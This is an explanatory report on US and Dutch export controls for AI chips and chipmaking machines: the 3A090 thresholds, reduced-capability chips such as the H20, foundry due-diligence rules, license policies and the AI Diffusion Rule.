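# US and Dutch export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines: thresholds, reduced-capability products and measured effects

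## What the two governments restrict, and why

An export control requires sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has controlled exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them, with China as the main target. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells the most advanced of those machines, and the Dutch government has required licenses for its own list of chipmaking equipment since 2023. Both sets of rules apply to the same supply chain. An American company such as Nvidia designs a chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it with Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and a server maker builds it into a computer that could be sold anywhere.

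### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the many parallel multiplications that AI models need, such as Nvidia's H100. A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and the computer produces text by multiplying its input by those numbers, layer after layer.

Training finds good values for a model's parameters. The chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, calculate which way to adjust every parameter to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, with the parameters fixed. A developer trains a given model once or a few times, then runs inference for as long as the model has customers.

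A chip's processing speed, the number of operations it can do per second, mostly determines how long training takes. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need roughly 500 years to do this, while 10,000 of them would need about 18 days. With chips half as fast, a developer would need twice as many chips or twice the time, and would spend more money and use more electricity.

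Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read and write its attached memory, and it tends to limit inference. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, or only the active ones in designs that use part of the model at a time. Reading 70 billion parameters of one byte each means reading 70 gigabytes per token. Memory that delivers 3,500 gigabytes a second then allows at most 50 tokens a second for one user, however fast the processor is. Operators serve many users with each pass through the memory, which raises total output but not the ceiling for each user. This is why accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. US controls on AI hardware concentrated on the processor until December 2024, when they were extended to memory, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of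 (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a legal commentary.

Interconnect bandwidth is how fast chips in a cluster can exchange data. The 10,000 chips in the example have to pool their corrections to the parameters at every step. Because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory, groups of chips also hold different slices of it and pass partial results back and forth. Chips compute nothing while they wait for one another, so slow links hinder the training of large models most and hardly affect a small model that runs on a single chip.

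A chip designer can reduce one of these three properties without changing the others. Nvidia has done so for China, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes. In the A800, its Chinese version of the A100, Nvidia lowered the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The later H20 has fewer processing cores than the H100, but its fast memory suits it to inference. A chip that is good mainly at inference still helps with training, because developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes many attempted answers, which is inference, and the training process rewards the good ones.

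### How a US license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. Exporters start with the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code called an export control classification number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 defines restricted AI chips. BIS created it in October 2022, along with ECCN 4A090 for computers that contain such chips, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). ECCN 3A090 defines chips by their technical properties, so it can cover a new product from the day of its launch, even if BIS does not know about the product.

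If the product matches an entry, the need for a license depends on where the product is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which puts it under the strictest treatment. Some sales qualify for a license exception, which replaces the full application with a set of conditions. For certain chips not meant for data centers, for example, the exporter notifies BIS and waits 25 days for clearance. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes this procedure.

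If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides under a published review policy. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will normally refuse, "case-by-case" means it weighs each application, and a "presumption of approval" means it will normally agree. The US government can open or close a market by changing this policy without changing the control list. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for some AI chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still consider and approve individual applications under a presumption of denial.

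BIS can also impose license requirements by notifying companies privately. In late August 2022, some weeks before the first general rule, it told Nvidia and AMD that they now needed licenses to export certain chips to China.

The United States also restricts sales by buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, and exporters need a license to sell them items that other customers in the same country might buy freely. The strictest listings cover even ordinary goods. Wilson Sonsini describes 28 Chinese organizations that BIS linked to supercomputers for nuclear and other military work, and exporters can need a license to sell them even items outside the control list.

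The Entity List identifies companies by name, which is a weakness because companies can change their names. The Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2025 that the list reached only the firms and subsidiaries it named. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company that BIS had already listed, sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred some research teams and design technology with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed business with American suppliers.

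### How US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, chiefly by TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. The United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. According to Mondaq, the rule can apply even if the item is made wholly abroad, contains nothing American and never passes through the United States.

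A factory in Taiwan that makes a chip designed by a company in Shenzhen needs a BIS license to ship it to China if the chip meets the definition in ECCN 3A090. Neither company is American, but the requirement applies because the factory uses American software and American etching machines, as practically every advanced factory does. BIS first applied export controls this way against Huawei in 2020 and extended the approach to advanced AI chips in general in October 2022.

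The rule works only if the factory knows who it is dealing with. Huawei got around it by using design firms as go-betweens to have its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to industry requests for clearer procedures with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers the checks that chip factories and packaging companies make on their customers. BIS tightened those checks again in November 2026. It also kept the foreign direct product rule for AI chips worldwide. A chip that falls under that rule stays under US jurisdiction even after somebody builds it into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

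### What the Netherlands controls

American controls cover AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking machines and some support by US citizens and companies. The Dutch national list is much narrower. It covers equipment for lithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon), deposition (laying down thin films of material), etching (cutting the pattern into them) and metrology (measuring the result), plus related software and technology, but not AI chips. Finland's national list does cover AI chips, as Lester (2026) notes in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*. EU law allows one member state to require licenses for items on another's list.

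An Nvidia accelerator in a Rotterdam warehouse is therefore not on the Dutch list, but two other sets of rules may still apply to it. US law applies when the chip's owner re-exports it. The European Union also has a common list of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) that binds all its members. That list includes a good deal of chipmaking equipment and, according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, some advanced integrated circuits. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports that the EU extended both parts on November 20, 2026. The Dutch list is for machines that the common list leaves out. When the EU added more equipment to its list in November 2025, the Dutch government shortened and reissued its own list to match.

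The Dutch procedure broadly resembles the American one. Exporters apply for each sale outside the EU, and the government decides case by case. According to its letter to parliament, the Dutch government weighs the product's properties and possible uses, the end user and the destination country. The Foreign Ministry told the Dutch trade magazine Computable that the measure was not an export ban. According to the magazine, in practice it is aimed mainly at China and follows American policy.

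The Netherlands has its own control list partly because Washington prefers that allies restrict exports themselves. In December 2024, BIS claimed authority over foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and told exporters to presume that all of them do. According to Mondaq, this covers virtually every such machine in the world. But BIS exempted countries that align their controls with US policy, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Washington had by then negotiated such an alignment with the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch list lets the Netherlands make its own decisions about ASML's machines, provided they roughly match US policy.

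### The stated aim, and the rival account

In the explanatory note to its 2023 regulation, the Dutch government wrote that exports of advanced chipmaking equipment not on the EU control list could create a risk to public security (Staatscourant, 2023). The Foreign Ministry said that the chips made with such machines can play an important part in advanced military applications.

The US government explains its controls at greater length than the Dutch government does, and its reasons have changed little from rule to rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tied the controls to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and said that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of all three. It wrote that China wants the chips "to further its goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States". *Addressing Remote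 Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the November rule on renting computing power abroad, adds cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation to the list of feared uses.

That rule calls AI chips "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors". Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the technologies in the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not revise older regulations, so American export rules now use both terms with the same meaning.

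Many people who follow the controls say instead that Washington wants to stay ahead. In Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), lawyers inferred that BIS's primary concern was continued US leadership in AI. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Chris McGuire defended the controls as a powerful tool in the technological competition with China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says Washington acts to preserve its lead.

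The two accounts overlap in law because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, treats American leadership in technology as part of national security. How BIS treats Chinese civilian uses with no obvious military value helps to tell them apart. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products and posts for users, from the November 2026 rule on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. A government trying to weaken Chinese companies as competitors would hardly have spared online retailers and social media. Yet the rest of the rule applies to any company headquartered in China, whether or not it has military ties, and BIS says openly that it means to hinder these companies from training advanced models. The rule's defenders can fairly point out that Chinese policies put commercial technology to military use and that one general-purpose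 model can serve both civilian and military purposes. That argument also implies that, for the most advanced models, protecting security and holding back China's AI industry are nearly the same in practice.

Commercial interests complicate both accounts. The controls reduce Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China, so a government interested only in sales would drop them, as some in the industry want. Since 2025 Washington has also eased some controls in return for payments or trade concessions. In July 2025 BIS lifted license requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms, and in August it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for 15% of the proceeds, the Congressional Research Service reports. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200, also in exchange for payment to the government,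 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Some former officials objected to bargaining over national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. Their objection has merit, because if a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the US Treasury does not make it less dangerous. A better argument for such sales is that they might help preserve the US lead by keeping Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers.

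### Main steps, 2019 to November 2026

The Congressional Research Service lists the US measures chronologically up to September 2025, and Reuters covers later developments up to November 2026. The Dutch amendments are in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2024; Staatscourant, 2025, January and November issues).

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | US | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List |
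| May 2020 | US | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei |
| August 2022 | US | BIS notifies Nvidia and AMD of license requirements for China |
| October 7, 2022 | US | BIS issues the first general controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| January 2023 | US | BIS adds Macau to the October 2022 controls |
| June 30, 2023 | Netherlands | The government publishes its national list of chipmaking equipment |
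| October 17, 2023 | US | BIS tightens the chip controls and extends them to more countries |
| April 4, 2024 | US | Corrections to the October 2023 rules take effect |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The government replaces its equipment list |
| December 2, 2024 | US | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines |
| January 15, 2025 | US | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license requirement |
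| January 16, 2025 | US | BIS publishes new rules on checks by chip factories and packagers |
| April 1, 2025 | Netherlands | A further revision of the equipment list takes effect |
| April 2025 | US | BIS requires licenses for Nvidia's H20 |
| May 13, 2025 | US | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | US | BIS approves H20 and MI308 sales to China |
| November 24, 2025 | Netherlands | The government reissues its list after an EU-wide update |
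| December 2025 | US | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China |
| January 15, 2026 | US | BIS publishes a revised license policy for certain AI chips |
| November 19, 2026 | US | The rule on remote access takes effect and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule |
| November 20, 2026 | EU | An updated EU-wide dual-use list takes effect |

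## How US rules decide which chips are covered

US rules define restricted AI chips by numerical limits, such as calculations per second, so a company can design a chip that falls just under a limit. BIS has changed the limits repeatedly since October 2022, usually because a chip that the old limits did not cover turned out to be nearly as useful as the restricted ones.

### October 2022: processing speed and links

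The first version of ECCN 3A090 covered a chip only if it reached two limits. Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with chips other than its memory at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 4,992 on speed and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS seems to have set the limits to cover it.

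Covering only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and link speed suited the aim of hindering large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. But a seller could take a chip out of the entry by reducing either speed below its limit. Nvidia's A800 kept the A100's processing speed but had slower links. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. BIS (2025) later explained that it had learned that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

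Companies also had trouble applying the speed test. In comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published with its 2023 revision, one company pointed out that the rule didn't define "operations" and that the industry didn't use the word consistently. Another asked whether the data handling inside a network router counted. BIS answered that it had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment, but agreed that the speed measure was ambiguous. It considered writing a practical manual but decided to simplify the entry's text instead.

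### October 2023: TPP and performance density

The revised entry uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically do each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula has a 2 in it, and 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does a chip that does 300 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers.

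Three rules in the notes to the entry make the result hard to manipulate. If a chip handles several number formats, the exporter has to use the one that gives the highest TPP. The exporter also has to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. That speed has to be for dense calculations, without the doubling that chipmakers often advertise for data with many zeros that the chip can skip.

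Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with zero-skipping. Without zero-skipping, the figure is half that, 989.5 trillion, and multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the TPP by the 814-square-millimeter area of the H100's die (the piece of silicon that holds its circuits) gives a performance density of 19.4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the entry in February 2025 with these limits:

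- **3A090.a:** a TPP of 4,800 or more; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Entry 3A090 no longer has an interconnect transfer-rate test, so a chip can't avoid the entry by using slower links. In the 2023 rule, however, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the test. The A800 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the A100, 4,992, and falls under 3A090.a.

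BIS needed a density limit because TPP describes a single chip. If 4,800 TPP were the only limit, a designer could divide the H100's die into four chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, and a buyer could use all four in place of one H100. But each of the four would still have the H100's density of 19.4, which puts it in 3A090.a. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, needs at least 811 square millimeters of silicon to keep its density below 5.92. That is close to the largest area a lithography machine normally prints in one exposure, about 858 square millimeters.

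The applicable die area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the upright kind that chipmakers adopted at about the 16-nanometer generation, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding older silicon to the package. Switched-off circuits on a modern die do count. Nvidia's H20 has a low density because its die is as large as the H100's but has most of its processing capacity switched off.

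The 1.6 density floor in 3A090.b makes little difference for a single-die chip, because a TPP of 2,400 on the largest printable die gives a density of 2.8. The most powerful single-die data center chip outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b would therefore have a TPP just under 2,400 on a die of at least about 750 square millimeters. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 on a die of 814 square millimeters.

Very small chips also fall outside the entry, because density does not matter below a TPP of 1,600. A chip with a tenth of the H100's die would have a TPP of 1,583, so neither paragraph would cover it. Ten such chips would match the H100's TPP, but each would need its own memory, and they would exchange data over circuit boards, which is far slower than moving it within one piece of silicon. This gap is probably not serious for large training runs.

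Neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if it was not designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8. A data center chip with those numbers would fall under 3A090.a, but the entry does not cover the RTX 4080. It does cover the RTX 4090, which is also a gaming card, because that card has a TPP of about 5,300.

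BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing for chips in between. Exporters can use it if they notify BIS and BIS does not object. It covers data center chips in 3A090.b and chips like the RTX 4090 that exceed 4,800 but are not meant for data centers. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) called this band a "gray zone", where a chip that met the limits but went against the rule's purpose could later face further restrictions. The notices let BIS see what companies were selling just below the main limit.

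The limits also apply to general-purpose computers, which fall under ECCN 4A090 if they contain even one 3A090 chip. BIS refused one commenter's request to exempt computers with a single such chip, because companies could then have shipped restricted chips inside larger machines.

### December 2024: high-bandwidth memory

TPP and density measure the processor but not its memory. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list as 3A090.c. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its efforts to build its own chip industry. Chinese companies that design their own processors still need fast memory to go with them, and 3A090.c made that memory harder to buy abroad.

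The rules cover memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, calculated by dividing the memory's bandwidth by the area of its stack or package. This limit falls well between HBM3, the generation of high-bandwidth memory in the H100, and GDDR6, the memory in many graphics cards. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7 per square millimeter. A typical GDDR6 chip delivers about 64 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimeters, or about 0.4 per square millimeter. The limit applies whether or not the memory conforms to the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by departing slightly from that standard.

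BIS excluded HBM from its HBM controls if the memory shares a package with a processor and the package's main function is processing. The rules treat that package as a processor and apply the TPP and density limits to it. As a result, for several months an exporter needed a license to send HBM stacks to China but not to send an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of HBM.

### April 2025: the letter on the H20

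The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. Its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the A800's. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip generates text, so the H20 could compete at that task with chips that the 2023 rule kept out of China.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. BIS thus brought back interconnect bandwidth, a test it had dropped in 2023, and added memory bandwidth.

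BIS did this through a letter to the company and left the text of 3A090 unchanged. A letter takes effect quickly, and BIS does not have to negotiate its wording with the whole industry. But it binds only the companies that receive it, and other chip designers cannot read the exact limits in the published regulations, which is a drawback for a limit meant to cover "equivalent" chips.

### January 2026: a band for licensed sales

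In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some applications for chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (DRAM is working memory, and HBM is a fast form of it). These chips stay under 3A090 and still need licenses. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,918, less than half a percent under the limit.

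This rule introduced a published limit on memory bandwidth for whole AI chips. Total DRAM bandwidth includes both HBM and ordinary graphics memory, so replacing one with the other does not help a chip qualify. It also includes memory outside the chip's package, unless the exporter already counts the connection to that memory as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the band does not limit it.

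The band has no density limit either. Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H200, has two dies in one package. A chip with only one of those dies would be within both limits, with a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, but it would have a higher density than the H200. BIS kept such new designs out by limiting case-by-case review to chips that were already commercially available in the United States when it published the rule.

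### How six chips compare

The other TPP figures come from the same calculation as the H100's. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,992, and its 826-square-millimeter die gives a density of 6.0. The H20 does 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. The H200 has the H100's processor with faster memory, so its TPP and density are the same. AMD's figure for the MI325X is 1,307.4 trillion, for a TPP of 20,918. Nvidia's figures for the B200 come to about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without zero-skipping, for a TPP of about 36,000.

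Densities for the MI325X and B200 are approximate because they rest on outside estimates of die area. This uncertainty does not affect their classification, since both chips are far above 4,800 TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) provides a rough check on the TPP of the H100 and H200. It cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP, the limit for data centers in the November 2026 rule, equals about 750 of either chip, or 16,000 TPP per chip.

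The table applies every rule to every chip, including chips that came out after the rule.

| | A100 | H100 | H20 | H200 | MI325X | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 | 20,918 | 36,000 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 | about 9 | about 22 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 1,024 | 1,800 |
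| October 2022 limits | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| October 2023 limits | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | Not covered | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| April 2025 letter | Already covered | Already covered | License required | Already covered | Already covered | Already covered |
| January 2026 band | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside |

The H20 falls inside the 2026 band only because it is below both limits. 3A090 does not cover the chip, so its license requirement came from the letter.

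### Chips from outside factories

These limits depend on someone knowing a chip's real performance. Nvidia knows the performance of the chips it sells, but a contract chipmaker such as TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not. The rules call this kind of company a front-end fabricator, or foundry. A separate company, known as an OSAT, may then package and test the chips, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains.

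In 2023 BIS told foundries to suspect a restricted chip if a product had more than 50 billion transistors and contained HBM, whatever the customer claimed. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this was not enough. Chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the limits. The processor in Nvidia's RTX 4080 has about 46 billion, and its TPP and performance density would put it in 3A090.a if Nvidia sold it for data centers. A customer could also order dies just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package several of them into one powerful chip. Contracts sometimes forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design files, and even with the files its engineers may struggle to work out the chip's performance.

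BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or OSAT must now presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers if it is from the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer, or has non-planar transistors. BIS chose this test because a customer can lie about TPP, whereas a foundry knows its own manufacturing process and can count transistors with the OSAT's help.

The January 2025 rule gave foundries and OSATs three ways to overcome the presumption:

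- An approved or authorized designer states the chip's TPP and density, and they are below the limits. BIS approves designers individually. Designers in Taiwan and certain allied countries could count as authorized if they agreed to supply information that the foundry would report to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
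- An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those in 2029 or later. The text that BIS published in February 2025 gives no figure for 2028. The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimeter. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 300-square-millimeter chip would have an estimated 30 billion. The estimate is usually higher than the true count, so a result under the limit is safe. For borderline cases, the foundry can count the transistors in the design file.

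BIS expected the rule to add only 375 license applications a year. Authorized designers initially had until April 13, 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS (2026) postponed the deadline shortly before that date.

The November 2026 rule is much stricter. According to National Law Review, BIS removed the two transistor-count routes for designers in China and the other countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also removed them for designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. These designers generally need to be approved or authorized, however few transistors their chips have. BIS also began to require a license for 3A090.a chips by designers that are neither approved nor authorized, whatever the destination. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers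 cannot qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Within days, TSMC reportedly paused several shipments while it checked designers' compliance. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report whose source said the effect reached far beyond data center chips, to phone processors, autonomous driving and other consumer electronics. The 16- and 14-nanometer processes are about ten years old. The pause also affected designers outside China, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), which adds that TSMC has not confirmed it.

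The complaint is fair. A television chip with 5 billion transistors and no HBM is not an AI accelerator, and until November a foundry could establish that by counting transistors. But a foundry can't tell from a transistor count who is really ordering a chip, and Huawei had already used go-betweens to get AI chips made at TSMC. BIS now sorts these designers' chips largely by who designed them rather than by performance. This makes evasion harder, but it also burdens many chips that pose no risk.

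### Where the metrics fall short

TPP is a theoretical peak that no chip sustains on real work. The training example in the first section used a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak. A rival chip with the same TPP but poorer software might sustain only 20%, so a developer would need twice as many. Sustained speed would be a better measure of what a buyer gets, but it depends on the model, the software and the buyer's engineers, and it can improve after the sale. An exporter can look up a chip's peak speed on a data sheet, and an outside laboratory can check it. Peak speed is therefore a reasonable basis for a legal limit, though a poor way to compare the real computing power of two countries.

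Memory is a bigger problem because it can reverse the ranking. The model from the first section has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, so it fits in either chip's memory. If the chip reads all 70 gigabytes to produce each token for one user, the H100's memory allows at most 48 tokens a second and the H20's at most 57, although the H20 has less than a sixth of the TPP.

When a chip serves many users at once, each pass through the memory serves all of them, so processing speed matters more. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the H100's 8-bit peak would allow roughly 14,000 tokens a second and the H20's about 2,100, though real systems fall well short of both figures. The H20 is therefore better than the H100 for quick replies to a few users, but much worse for training or for a busy service with short requests. Whether the 2023 rule was right to leave out the H20 depends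 on which of these uses worries the US government most. A limit based on processing speed alone becomes harder to defend as developers train models with more reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference.

The limits also apply to each chip separately, so a buyer can match the TPP of one H100 with about seven H20s. That takes more money, electricity and space, but 3A090 does not prevent it, and BIS has only recently begun to add up the computing power that foreign data centers supply to Chinese companies. The rule for graphics cards has a similar weakness because it depends on how a company designs and markets a chip, and a buyer can still put gaming cards into a server.

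Finally, the limits have stayed the same while chips have improved. BIS told commenters in 2023 that it would review the limits regularly, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that updates would come at least once a year. Yet the TPP and density limits in 3A090.a and .b are still those of October 2023, and the 4,800 figure dates from 2022. That figure is 96% of the A100's TPP, 30% of the H100's and 13% of the B200's.

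Fixed limits become tighter each year relative to the best chips, without any new rule, which is an advantage for a government that wants the widest possible lead. One commenter warned in 2023 that the pressure on China to find ways around the controls would grow as the gap widened. Fixed limits also gradually cover ordinary products, such as the RTX 4090. The January 2026 band will also become tighter relative to the best chips. Its ceiling of 21,000 is already only 58% of the B200's TPP, and Nvidia has since released faster chips, so BIS will repeatedly have to decide whether to raise it.

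## Which countries, owners and data centers need a license

A chip above the limits in ECCN 3A090 can still go to many buyers without a license. In October 2022, whether a sale needed a license depended almost entirely on the country of delivery. In 2023 BIS added a test of who owned the buyer, and in November 2026 it added a test of who uses the computing power after the sale. A seller now has to check all three.

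### Destination and ownership

The first rule required a license to ship restricted chips to China, including Hong Kong. Macau counted as a separate destination, according to BIS's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule*, and shipments there needed no license until January 2023. Because the rule depended on where the chips were going, a Chinese technology company could have its Singapore subsidiary order them for a data center in Singapore. The seller needed no license unless some other control applied, such as an Entity List entry.

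BIS dealt with this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. Under the rule, sellers need a license for any buyer headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. The same applies if the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is headquartered there, so sales to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary need a license. Chinese founders, staff or minority shareholders do not by themselves make a company Chinese under the headquarters test, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad.

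BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries in 2023, because traders were sending chips to China through third countries. Mondaq counts 43 countries to which exports needed a license after the change, including most of the Middle East.

Neither test clearly covered a Chinese company that rented chips instead of buying them. The 2023 rule applied to chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, but BIS did not specify whether a chip in a Malaysian data center was "for" the Chinese customer who rented it. Its older advice on cloud computing suggested that it was not. BIS had written that supplying computing capacity falls outside the export regulations because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and describes it as widely cited.

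### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published a much broader system five days before it left office. In BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the bureau required a license for the most advanced chips to every country in the world, and then exempted or limited buyers according to three groups of countries. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets them out:

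- **Eighteen allies,** including Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could receive unlimited quantities, unless the buyer had a parent company in an arms-embargoed country.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau** faced a presumption of denial, as did their companies abroad.
- **All other countries** had a default allocation of 790 million TPP each, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country could as much as double this by making security commitments to Washington.

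A buyer could also import chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Large cloud companies from the United States and some allied countries could apply for a single authorization to build data centers abroad. Companies that received it had to keep at least 75% of their restricted chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also created the first export control on model weights, the parameters of a trained model, which applied to the most advanced models with unpublished weights.

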